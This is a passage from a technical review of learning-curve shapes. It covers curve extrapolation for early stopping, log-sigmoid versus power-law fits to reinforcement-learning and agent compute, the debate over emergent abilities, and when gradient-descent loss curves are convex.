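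1. Measure validation accuracy during training, ten times per epoch for fully connected networks and twice for convolutional ones, a design for images.
2. Model the curve as a weighted sum of eleven formulas plus random noise, $y_t=\sum_k w_k f_k(t)+\varepsilon$.
3. Rule out negative weights and any curve that ends lower than it starts.
4. Draw many sets of constants and weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each set in proportion to its probability given the measurements.
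5. Extend every sampled curve to the final epoch, and estimate the probability that the run will beat the best network so far.
6. Every 30 epochs, stop the run if that probability is 5% or less, and give the search program the predicted error in place of the real one.

If the best network so far reached 80% accuracy, and only 30 of 1,000 sampled curves end above 80%, the current run has about a 3% chance of beating it, so training stops.

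Domhan and colleagues' eleven formulas have only six distinct shapes. The exp4, Janoschek and Weibull curves are one stretched exponential with its constants written in three ways. The Hill and log-power curves are both the MMF curve with a starting accuracy of zero, and pow3 is a special case of pow4. The vapour-pressure, inverse-logarithm and log-log-linear curves are the other three shapes. The weighted sum still has 48 unknown numbers, and the first forecast for a convolutional network uses only 60 measurements. That is one reason to sample many plausible curves instead of trusting a single best fit.

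The method adds the formulas together because averaging them by their probability had often put too much confidence in one imperfect formula, as Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2014) found in a workshop version of the study.

| Networks and data | Networks tried per search | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 100 | Average search time fell from 40 to 18 hours |
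| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 500 | Reached 1% error in about 60% of the time |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 150 | At least twice as fast |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 150 | Almost twice as fast |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 100 | About 8 days, against an estimated 20 or more |

The shortened searches found networks about as good as those from full-length searches. The search over small convolutional networks trained each one for at most 100 epochs and first checked it at epoch 30, so even perfect forecasts could not have made that search more than about 3.3 times as fast.

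These figures measure the quality of decisions, not the accuracy of predictions. A prediction can be wrong by several points and still lead to the right decision when the run is 20 points behind. The searches also used only fixed or smoothly falling learning rates, so they did not test the formulas on curves with jumps.

### Exponentials, power laws and learned forecasters

The earlier *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) assumes that a run's loss decays roughly exponentially towards an unknown final value. Its method keeps ten partly trained models and three new ones as candidates. In each round, it trains the model whose next measurement should give the most information about which one will end up best. It can pause a run and return to it later, whereas Domhan and colleagues' rule ends a run for good.

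The model behind Freeze-Thaw is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. It relates the losses at times $t$ and $t'$ through

$$k(t,t')=\frac{\beta^\alpha}{(t+t'+\beta)^\alpha}$$

This is the gamma-distributed mixture of exponentials again, so although Freeze-Thaw starts from exponentials, its forecasts are sums of shifted power laws.

Domhan and colleagues reported that Freeze-Thaw had worked for simpler models, such as logistic regression, but not yet for deep networks, possibly because it relies on one type of curve. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) adds that noise can make its forecasts wrong. In reinforcement learning, performance often drops sharply in the middle of a good run, and a method that assumes smooth decay then forecasts a poor result and stops the run.

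MCMC is also slow. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replaced the sampling with LC-PFN, the forecasting network that later researchers retrained on dataset-size curves. They generated 10 million artificial curves from weighted sums of three formulas: a power law, a stretched exponential and an inverse logarithm. Adding more formulas brought no significant improvement, as expected given how much the original eleven overlap. The largest version needed about eight hours of training, which only had to be done once. It then made each forecast in about 0.05 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for the best MCMC setting. On artificial curves, it also assigned more probability to the actual outcomes than that setting did.

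On 20,000 real curves from four benchmarks, LC-PFN did better than MCMC with the same three formulas on three benchmarks and about as well on the fourth. Adriaensen and colleagues then used LC-PFN with Domhan's 5% rule, checking after every epoch. On 45 of 53 datasets, this found good networks 2 to 6 times as fast as training every network to the end. On five more, it was up to twice as fast.

On the remaining three datasets, all from a benchmark of image networks called NAS-Bench-201, every stopping rule failed, including the common rule of stopping after several epochs without improvement. Adriaensen and colleagues suspect the reason is that the curves have an inflection point unlike anything in the artificial data. The networks trained on a cosine schedule, and the late fall in the learning rate probably caused the inflection. If so, the forecaster failed because it was given no information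 about the schedule.

In *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Kadra, Wistuba and colleagues (2023) model validation performance after $b$ epochs with a single family of curves, the power law $\alpha+\beta b^{-\gamma}$. A neural network predicts the three constants from a run's hyperparameters, so every partial run helps to forecast the others. The forecast combines the predictions of five such networks, and the spread of those predictions measures the uncertainty. The search program picks the most promising setting, trains it for one more epoch and refits the networks.

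On curves of about 50 epochs, fitting a separate three-constant power law to each run predicted the ranking of final results better than neural networks with 288 parameters. Sharing information across runs improved the ranking further. Kadra and colleagues compared their method with seven others in hyperparameter searches on 59 tasks. It had the best average rank in five of six comparisons, with a statistically significant lead in four of those, and was second in the sixth.

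This is good evidence that a power law is useful, but weaker evidence that it is the right shape. Kadra and colleagues did not include an exponential in their forecasting comparison, and they scored forecasts by whether they ranked the runs correctly. They also acknowledge that some curves diverge. Replacing each loss with the lowest so far, which removes any upturn, did not improve the results, and neither did formulas with a break or a shift.

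Work from 2026 relies less on the formula itself:

- *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) takes the typical shape from earlier runs on the same dataset, including runs that someone stopped early.
- *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) forecasts a run from its own early curves and hyperparameters, without comparing it with other runs.
- *CoRA-NAS* (2026), a method for choosing network designs, still extends the first few epochs with a blend of a power law and a log-linear curve, but only to correct a score that it computes before training. It also cites a finding that a simple summary of the training loss predicted the best designs better than extrapolated validation accuracy did.

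### Accuracy against computational cost

In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, a paper on the environmental cost of training, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) directly compared exponential and power-law fits. They wanted to measure how efficiently a model turns computation into accuracy. An existing measure was based on the assumption that accuracy approaches 100% exponentially, with a citation to Sorscher and colleagues. Their exponential, however, related error to the number of carefully selected examples, not to the cost of a single run.

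McGinness and colleagues fitted three formulas to accuracy $A$ against cost $t$, which can be in operations, energy or grams of carbon dioxide:

$$\text{exponential: } A=A_{\max}(1-e^{-kt})$$

$$\text{delayed exponential: } A=A_{\max}(1-e^{-k(t-t_0)})$$

$$\text{power law: } A=A_{\max}(1-\alpha t^{-\beta})$$

One study tested six models, two on each of three tasks: classifying pictures of clothing, judging the sentiment of sentences, and predicting income from census data. The power law fitted best on most of the six curves, especially after accuracy levelled off. The delayed exponential also fitted well. The plain exponential fitted badly because it has to start at zero accuracy, while a classifier that guesses between two classes already scores about 50%.

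The delayed exponential is the usual exponential with a ceiling, shifted by a delay $t_0$ that is often negative. For a two-way task that starts at 50% and levels off at 90%, $t_0$ is about $-0.8/k$, as if training had begun earlier. The delayed exponential and the power law each have three constants, so the comparison between them is fair. However, it covers only six curves, and McGinness and colleagues describe the accuracy in their main example as training accuracy, which may not match accuracy on unseen data.

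They nevertheless recommend reporting the exponential's $k$, because one number is easier to compare than the power law's two, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But if the curve is a power law, the fitted $k$ depends on how long the run lasted. On all three tasks, the model with the higher $k$ produced less carbon dioxide in training, but with only three pairs of models, this would happen by chance one time in eight.

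## When do returns to training rise before they fall?

The first unit of training effort always brings the largest gain under a power law, an exponential or a logarithm, but some real curves start slowly. If a model has to get ten tokens right to earn a point, its score rises little while it still gets half of them wrong. A model that learns from its own successes also improves little until it sometimes succeeds. In both cases, returns rise at first and then fall as accuracy nears its ceiling. Researchers usually describe such curves with a log-sigmoid.

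### The log-sigmoid formula

For training effort $C$, the accuracy on a log-sigmoid curve is

$$f(C)=\frac{A}{1+(m/C)^B}$$

$A$ is the ceiling, $m$ is the effort at which accuracy reaches half the ceiling, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. This is the MMF4 formula from the Learning Curve Database with the starting accuracy set to zero.

Write $q$ for the share of the ceiling already reached. Differentiating gives the return per proportional increase in effort and the return per unit of effort:

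$$\frac{dq}{d\ln C}=B\,q(1-q),\qquad \frac{dq}{dC}=\frac{B\,q(1-q)}{C}$$

The expression on the left is the slope on a logarithmic axis. The product $q(1-q)$ is largest at $q=1/2$, so on that axis every log-sigmoid is S-shaped and steepest halfway up, whatever the value of $B$. The return per unit of effort is also divided by $C$, which pulls it down as effort grows. Differentiating once more gives

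$$\frac{d^2q}{dC^2}=\frac{B\,q(1-q)}{C^2}\,\big[B(1-2q)-1\big]$$

The bracket is positive only while $q$ is below $(B-1)/(2B)$. If $B$ is 1 or less, the bracket is never positive and returns fall from the start. If $B$ exceeds 1, returns rise until the curve has completed that fraction of its climb, which happens at an effort of $m\left(\frac{B-1}{B+1}\right)^{1/B}$.

| $B$ | Share of the ceiling at which returns start to fall | Effort at that point | Growth in effort from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
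|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6,561-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 81-fold |
| 1.5 | 17% | 0.34 $m$ | 19-fold |
| 2 | 25% | 0.58 $m$ | 9-fold |
| 3 | 33% | 0.79 $m$ | 4.3-fold |

However large $B$ is, returns start to fall before the curve is halfway up.

As with the exponential, falling returns can look like rising returns on a logarithmic effort axis. With $B=0.8$ and a ceiling of 100%, accuracy is 0.4% at $m/1000$, 2.5% at $m/100$, 14% at $m/10$ and 50% at $m$, but each extra unit of effort adds less accuracy than the one before.

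Like MMF4, the curve approaches a saturating power law when $C$ is much larger than $m$, here with exponent $B$. By the time the curve is 90% of the way to its ceiling, the power law overstates the remaining gap by only about 11%. A log-sigmoid therefore differs from a power law mainly early in training, and the two are hard to tell apart using only measurements taken late in training.

### A reinforcement-learning run of 100,000 GPU-hours

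The best-known use of the formula is in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, for which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) In their experiments, a language model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Every 100 steps the team tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and recorded the share of attempts that were correct. They measured the climb from the starting score $R_0$:

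$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(m/C)^B}$$

In the longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. A log-sigmoid curve fitted to the measurements between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the later ones. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same measurements predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem at every attempt. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74 while the log-sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The power law predicted the right ceiling only when it was fitted to late measurements, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

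The fitted constants, $B=1.70$ and $m=10{,}909$ GPU-hours, show why the power law went wrong:

| GPU-hours | Share of the climb covered | Points added by the last doubling | Points added per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3.3% | – | – |
| 3,000 | 10.0% | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 6,000 | 26.6% | 16.6 | 5.5 |
| 12,000 | 54.0% | 27.5 | 4.6 |
| 24,000 | 79.3% | 25.2 | 2.1 |
| 48,000 | 92.5% | 13.3 | 0.6 |
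| 96,000 | 97.6% | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Under a power law, the gain in accuracy shrinks by a constant factor with each doubling of training effort. Here the gains per doubling grow at first. The closest power-law fit has nearly equal gains, which requires a very small exponent and the highest possible ceiling.

The successful forecast was easier than it sounds, because by 50,000 GPU-hours the fitted curve had covered 93% of its climb and the next doubling could add at most 3 points of pass rate. Repeating the last measurement would also have been nearly right. The log-sigmoid's main advantage is that it gave the right ceiling, whereas a power law fitted to the same data was badly wrong.

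### What the fitted values of B imply

The ten values of $B$ that Khatri and colleagues report, one per curve, are all above 1 and range from 1.09 to 2.44. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas above.

| Run | $B$ | $m$, in GPU-hours | Ceiling | Share of the climb with rising returns | Returns start to fall at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 1.92 | 2,542 | 61.0% | 24% | 1,400 GPU-hours |
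| 8 attempts per problem | 2.44 | 2,542 | 58.5% | 30% | 1,800 |
| Larger model | 1.65 | 4,242 | 71.0% | 20% | 1,800 |
| Large batches (the longest run) | 1.70 | 10,909 | 64.5% | 21% | 4,900 |
| Longer answers | 1.89 | 11,272 | 64.5% | 24% | 6,000 |
| Mathematics and code together, scored on code | 1.09 | 1,675 | 61.5% | 4% | 90 |

Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that every run began with rising returns. The direct evidence for that is thin, because Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits. In most runs, returns start to fall before that point or soon after it, so the rising part of the curve is mostly extrapolated back into the excluded period. They describe the pass rate in that early stretch as climbing fast and almost in a straight line, which would mean nearly constant returns.

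In the longest run, the rising stretch lies mostly inside the fitted range, but there was only about one test per 1,350 GPU-hours, so three or four measurements cover it. Leaving out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours, including the whole rising stretch, changes $B$ only from 1.70 to 1.67, so its value must come mainly from how fast the gap closes near the end. An exponent of 1.7 means that halving the remaining gap takes about 1.5 times as much compute, whereas halving the excess loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' law for pretraining takes about 90 times as much. The fits are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems levels off quickly, but weaker evidence that returns rise at the beginning.

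Short runs can undervalue methods that start slowly. At 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe had made 79% of its total improvement and the version with longer answers only 18%, but the longer-answer version's ceiling is 3.5 points higher. The margin of error for a ceiling, based on repeated runs, is about 2 points.

### Log-sigmoid or log-linear?

Many teams cannot afford to train until the curve levels off. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore uses a log-linear law, a logarithmic curve in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same amount to the score. The paper derives this law as an approximation to the log-sigmoid before saturation, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. Only the study's 20-million-parameter model size had enough data to determine the full log-sigmoid.

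The choice of formula matters here because returns on a logarithmic curve always fall. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas on measurements not used for fitting. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 coding problems in a second run. They fitted both curves to test scores through step 200, then continued training to step 350, by which time each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

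Through step 200, the log-linear and log-sigmoid curves were almost indistinguishable. The log-linear curve was closer to the data on three of the ten combinations of run and test, although it has one fewer constant. After step 200, the mathematics run followed the log-linear forecast more closely. The mixed run levelled off, and the log-sigmoid tracked it better on the mathematics tests, on a planning test and on the average of all five tests. Adding about a tenth more training problems changed which formula gave the better forecast. Forecasts were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

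Cheng and colleagues also fitted the log-sigmoid twice, once against GPU-hours and once against training steps. The table gives the resulting values of $B$.

| Test | Mathematics run, GPU-hours | Mathematics run, steps | Mixed run, GPU-hours | Mixed run, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 1.23 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 2.55 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 1.71 | 3.05 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
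| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 1.69 | 2.60 | 1.19 | 2.29 |

On three tests, the mixed run's returns fall throughout when measured against GPU-hours ($B \le 1$) but rise at first when measured against steps ($B > 1$). This happens because the model's answers grow longer during training, so later steps take more GPU-hours. If GPU-hours grow as steps to the power $p$, then $B$ against steps is $p$ times $B$ against GPU-hours.

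That rule also shows how uncertain the estimates are. The slopes of the log-linear fits imply a $p$ between about 1.3 and 1.5 on every test, but the ratios of the $B$ values range from 1.3 to 2.4. Much of that spread must be fitting error. The fitted ceilings are at least as uncertain. On LiveCodeBench, the fit for the mathematics run has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, although the data cover only a few thousand. For the mixed run on the same test, the ceiling is 48.5% when the curve is fitted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is fitted against steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the fitted ceilings as long-run limits.

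### Why learning from success can start slowly

Cheng and colleagues offer a simple model in which rising returns come from the learning itself. To solve a problem, the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training rewards only the strategies that work. Let $\pi$ be the probability of picking one of those. With a single training problem, equally likely strategies within each group and a fixed skill at carrying them out, $\pi$ grows at a rate close to

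$$\frac{d\pi}{dC}=K\,[\pi(1-\pi)]^2$$

where $K$ is a constant. One factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is there because training learns from the contrast between successes and failures, and there is little contrast when nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt succeeds. The other comes from how a network turns scores into probabilities: a given change in the scores moves a probability of 50% much more than one of 5%.

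The growth rate is about 28 times as high at $\pi=0.5$ as at $\pi=0.05$, and it falls symmetrically above 0.5. Returns therefore rise for a long stretch of training if the model starts with a 5% chance of success, and only fall if it starts above 50%. This agrees with the common experience that reinforcement learning struggles on problems the model almost never solves.

The model does less well at large $C$, where the gap $1-\pi$ shrinks as $1/C$. This exponent of 1 means slower improvement than in nearly all of Khatri and colleagues' fits. Cheng and colleagues prove that both the log-sigmoid and the log-linear law approximate these dynamics over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range. In their example, where $\pi$ goes from 0.65 to 0.95, the error is at most about 4.9 points for the log-sigmoid and 1.75 for the log-linear law. This explains the near tie through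 step 200 but gives no reason to trust either formula far beyond the data.

### Agents' working time

The log-sigmoid also describes how AI agents improve while they work on a task, without further training. An agent here is a language model that can run programs, submit its work for grading and try again, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, measures this improvement against hours of work. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering, formal proofs and games. Five models each worked on every task three times, for 12 hours each time.

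Averaged over all the tasks, the scores fit a log-sigmoid with a typical error of 0.39 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.72 for a straight line in log time. Part of that improvement comes from the log-sigmoid having three constants where the line has two. Three other S-shaped curves with three constants had errors of 0.398 to 0.404, and Seed's researchers accept that the quality of fit cannot distinguish the four curves. They prefer the log-sigmoid because of a theory in which solved parts of a task help unlock unsolved ones, so that progress is proportional to $q(1-q)$ in log time. They did not fit a saturating power law, which also has three constants but is always concave.

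Returns to working time fell over nearly the whole twelve hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 48.1 after six, 49.8 after eight, 50.9 after ten and 51.3 after twelve, so each further pair of hours added less than the one before. The same is true of three of the other four models, and the fourth had one gain that was 0.1 points larger than the previous one. If returns to working time rise at all, they do so within the first two hours, when every model earned more than two thirds of its final score.

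The scoring rule also shapes these curves. EdgeBench records the best score so far, which never falls and can rise through luck alone if an agent keeps trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, an exponential curve with falling returns. To separate luck from experience, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, in one continuous run or in six fresh two-hour attempts with only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the fresh attempts 36.1, so experience helps, but repeated attempts alone reach most of the score.

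Scores on single tasks do not follow the smooth curve of the average, and some stay on a plateau for hours and then jump. In one run, an agent tried to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The fit to a log-sigmoid improves steadily as more tasks are included in the average. An average can be smooth even if every task is solved in one jump, because it then reflects how many jumps have happened by each hour. The law describes how the times of these jumps are spread across the benchmark, and is little help in predicting an agent's progress on any one task.

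### All-or-nothing scoring

The scoring rule can also produce rising returns even when the underlying skill has falling returns throughout. Suppose that a model gets each token right with probability $1-n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ units of training effort, which is a concave power law with exponent 0.5. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is $(1-n^{-1/2})^{10}$.

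| Training effort $n$ | Accuracy per token | Points gained per unit of effort | Accuracy on ten tokens | Points gained per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0% | – | 0.1% | – |
| 8 | 64.6% | 3.66 | 1.3% | 0.29 |
| 16 | 75.0% | 1.29 | 5.6% | 0.54 |
| 32 | 82.3% | 0.46 | 14.3% | 0.54 |
| 64 | 87.5% | 0.16 | 26.3% | 0.38 |
| 128 | 91.2% | 0.06 | 39.6% | 0.21 |

The return in per-token accuracy shrinks at every step, while the return in whole-answer accuracy nearly doubles before it falls. For an answer of $k$ tokens, the whole-answer return begins to fall at $n=\left(\frac{k+2}{3}\right)^2$, where the second derivative changes sign. This is 16 units of training for ten tokens and 1,156 for a hundred. The longer answer has a much longer slow start, but its accuracy when returns begin to fall is about 5%, as it is for the shorter answer.

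A small test can hide the slow start. If true accuracy is 0.1%, a test of 200 questions has an 82% chance of recording no correct answers. The graph can then stay at zero and appear to jump, even though accuracy was rising gradually.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one wrong step in a real answer spoils the next, so errors tend to occur together. If they always did, accuracy on whole answers would equal accuracy per token, and the stretch of rising returns would vanish. Real curves lie somewhere between those for fully independent errors and those for errors that always occur together.

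### The debate over emergent abilities

All-or-nothing scoring is central to a long debate about large language models. According to *Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and small ones lack it. In their examples, models did no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and then did much better. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), earlier scaling laws had not predicted these sharp rises in accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the emergent abilities.

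Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scores like the one in the ten-token example. When they plotted the same results with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct tokens, most of the curves became smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues still allowed for some genuine jumps.

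Smooth improvement can look sudden when only whole answers are scored, but the rising returns are still real. Someone who needs a working program or a correct sum gets no value from an answer with nine of its ten tokens right, so for that person the returns to early training are close to zero. If the loss improves smoothly, though, the rise is easier to predict, because a developer can measure the loss in small models and estimate when whole answers will start to be correct.

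Jumps in a continuous measure are harder to dismiss as effects of all-or-nothing scoring. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers tracked how much in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, reduced loss. In all the models with more than one layer, this reduction grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the natural unit of log loss) to about 0.4. The average return was therefore at most 0.06 nats per billion tokens before the jump and about 0.1 during it. It was close to zero afterwards, so returns rose and then fell on a linear axis. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous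 measures of small models' output, including the length of the words they produce.

Other researchers question whether the jumps come from the abilities themselves. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On that view, larger models make better use of the examples in their prompts, and many abilities seem to appear at once because they all depend on that skill. The paper also cites Du and colleagues, who propose defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A curve that jumps when plotted against loss may be smooth when plotted against training effort, or the reverse.

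The two sides partly measure different things. The scoring argument is about finished models of different sizes on tests that demand exact answers, while the evidence for real jumps comes mostly from tracking particular skills through a training run. Both can be true at once, as in Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, where sudden drops in error on single subtasks added up to a smooth average. Small learners can show sudden drops too, and Yan and colleagues found some in the dataset-size curves of LCDB 1.1.

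## Is concavity guaranteed, and how often does it fail?

No theorem guarantees concavity for learning curves in general. It holds in some simple models of learning, for gradient descent on well-shaped losses, and for a few classical estimators when the data come from the assumed distribution. In the largest survey of real dataset-size curves, about one curve in ten violated concavity under a strict statistical test.

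### Averaging keeps concavity

The average of several concave curves is concave. Its marginal return is the average of theirs, so if none of those ever rises, the average can't either. If every task in a benchmark has diminishing returns, average accuracy on the benchmark therefore does too, and the same is true of accuracy averaged over learners. Averaging can change the formula, though, since an average of exponentials with different rates is not an exponential.

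A concave average curve does not imply that the individual curves are concave. If a learner solves each of many subtasks in one jump, no subtask has a concave curve, but the average is concave if the jumps become rarer as effort increases. Viering and Loog warn that a curve averaged over many problems can look quite different from the curve for any one of them.

Choosing the best of several learners does not preserve concavity. Suppose two learners both have diminishing returns, and a team always uses whichever is more accurate:

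| Training examples | Learner A | Learner B | Better of the two | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | – |
| 2,000 | 72.0% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 2 points |
| 3,000 | 73.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 4 points |
| 4,000 | 73.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 4 points |

The team's gain doubles where the curves cross, even though neither learner has increasing returns. Such crossings are common, as the comparison of logistic regression with decision trees showed.

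### Why new examples usually repeat old ones

In Novikov's model of rare situations, the error after $n$ random examples is the sum of the terms $p_k(1-p_k)^n$, where $p_k$ is the frequency of situation $k$. The next example lowers term $k$ by $p_k^2(1-p_k)^n$, and each further example multiplies that gain by $1-p_k$. For a situation that makes up 10% of all cases, the gains are 1, 0.9, 0.81 percentage points and so on. Each term is convex, so their sum is convex and accuracy is concave for any set of frequencies.

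The curve can stay concave even with forgetting. If each encounter with a situation teaches it with probability $w$ and erases that learning with probability $u$, the ceiling falls to $w/(w+u)$, but the curve stays concave as long as no situation makes up more than half of all cases.

Concavity depends on the learner mastering a situation at the first meeting. If it needs two meetings instead, the gain from the next example is the sum of $n\,p_k^3(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, which rises at first because of the factor $n$. With 1,000 equally common situations, the gain rises until about the thousandth example. With the Zipf frequencies used earlier ($\beta=1$), the first example adds nothing, the second adds 22.9 points, the third 18.3 and the fourth 11.2. These frequencies differ so much that the gains from common situations peak almost immediately, while those from rare situations rise slowly and peak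 at different times.

Returns can also rise if earlier learning helps with later learning. Novikov shows that the curve is S-shaped if all situations are equally common and the chance of mastering a new one is proportional to the share already mastered. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation, skill transfer and interference between skills. These omissions matter for concavity because transfer can make returns rise and interference can make accuracy fall.

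Similar reasoning applies to learners that do generalise. Viering and Loog describe Gaussian process regression, which estimates a smooth function by assuming that nearby inputs have similar outputs. The first few examples lie far apart, so each reduces the uncertainty around itself by the same amount, and the error falls almost in a straight line. Later examples lie near earlier ones, so they reduce the uncertainty less.

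### Gradient descent on a convex loss

For training-run curves, *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) gives an exact theorem on when the loss after each step of gradient descent traces a convex curve. A convex curve can't have a plateau followed by a sharp fall, so it rules out a plateau that might lead someone to stop training too early.

Barzilai and colleagues study gradient descent with a constant step size $\eta$ on a convex loss whose curvature never exceeds $L$. It is a textbook result that the loss then falls steadily to its minimum for any step size below $2/L$. They prove that the loss curve is also convex for step sizes up to $1.75/L$. Between $1.75/L$ and $2/L$ the loss still falls at every step, but the curve may not be convex.

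Their proof compares three successive points. Write $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients (the slopes of the loss) at those points. Three standard inequalities for such losses, added with weights 3/2, 1/2 and 1/2, show that the first step lowers the loss by more than the second, by at least

$$\left(\frac{7}{8L}-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)\|g_1-g_0\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\left\|g_2-\frac{g_0+g_1}{2}\right\|^2$$

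The second term is never negative. The first is never negative as long as $\eta$ is at most $7/(4L)$, which is $1.75/L$.

The paper shows that the limit is sharp using a loss that follows the parabola $x^2/2$ up to $x=1$ and then a straight line with slope 1. The loss has a maximum curvature of 1, and training starts at $x=-1.8$, where the loss is 1.62.

| Step size | Loss after one step | Loss after two steps | First fall | Second fall |
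|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.101 | 1.215 | 0.304 |
| 1.75 | 0.850 | 0.080 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| 1.9 | 1.120 | 0.039 | 0.500 | 1.081 |

With a step size of 1.9, the first step jumps over the minimum and lands on the straight part of the function, where the loss is still high. The slope there is only 1, so the second step is shorter and ends near the minimum. With a step size of exactly 1.75, the loss falls by the same amount in both steps.

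Gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, has no step-size threshold. Barzilai and colleagues prove that its loss curve is convex for every smooth convex loss, because the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, and that length never grows along the path.

According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the first version of their paper proved convexity only up to $1/L$. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro improved this to $1.5/L$, and the second version reached $1.75/L$.

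Le (2025), in *Convexity of Optimization Curves*, shows that if the loss is exactly quadratic, the curve is convex for step sizes up to $2/L$. The theorem's bound $L$ needs to hold only where the loss is no higher than at the start. But the guarantee disappears if the gradient is slightly wrong. Suppose gradient descent on the parabola $x^2/2$ starts at $x=1$ with a step size of 0.01. If the first gradient is 10% too small and the second 10% too large, the first step lowers the loss by 0.0090 and the second by 0.0107. A smaller step size doesn't help, because the exact gains from successive steps then differ by less than the error changes them. Le proves that no positive step size guarantees a convex curve under errors of this kind.

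This is a worst case, with errors chosen to be as harmful as possible. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the expected loss on a parabola still falls exponentially towards its floor. Such noise makes a single run uneven but leaves the average curve convex.

Le also gives a method whose loss curve is not convex even without noise. It adds a correction based on the difference between the last two gradients. On a parabola with a suitable step size, the loss goes from 1 to 0.04, stays at 0.04 for one step and then drops to 0.0016. Many practical training methods also use past gradients, so the theorem for plain gradient descent does not automatically apply to them.

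The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Barzilai and colleagues note that training speeds up as it descends if it starts near the top of a hill, where the loss curves downwards. On the hill $-x^2/2$, each step multiplies the distance from the top by $1+\eta$, so each fall in loss is $(1+\eta)^2$ times the one before. The theorem also covers only the loss that gradient descent minimises. Accuracy on unseen data can start to fall while that loss is still decreasing along a convex curve.

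### When more data makes a learner worse

Dataset-size curves are not guaranteed even to improve steadily. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call a learner monotone if one more random example never raises its expected loss. They studied learners that, like most standard methods, pick the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, and they evaluated each learner on the same loss it minimises.

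In one case, a learner fits a line through the origin, $y=hx$, by least squares. Nearly all the data points are $b$, with $x=0.1$ and $y=1$, and the rest, one in 100,000, are $a$, with $x=1$ and $y=1$. A slope of 10 fits $b$ perfectly, and the best slope for the whole distribution is 9.99.

Without any $a$ in the training set, the learner picks slope 10, which is almost ideal. If a single $a$ appears, it pulls the line towards slope 1, because a point with a large $x$ has more leverage, and the predictions for $b$ are then badly wrong. The expected loss follows from the formula for least squares:

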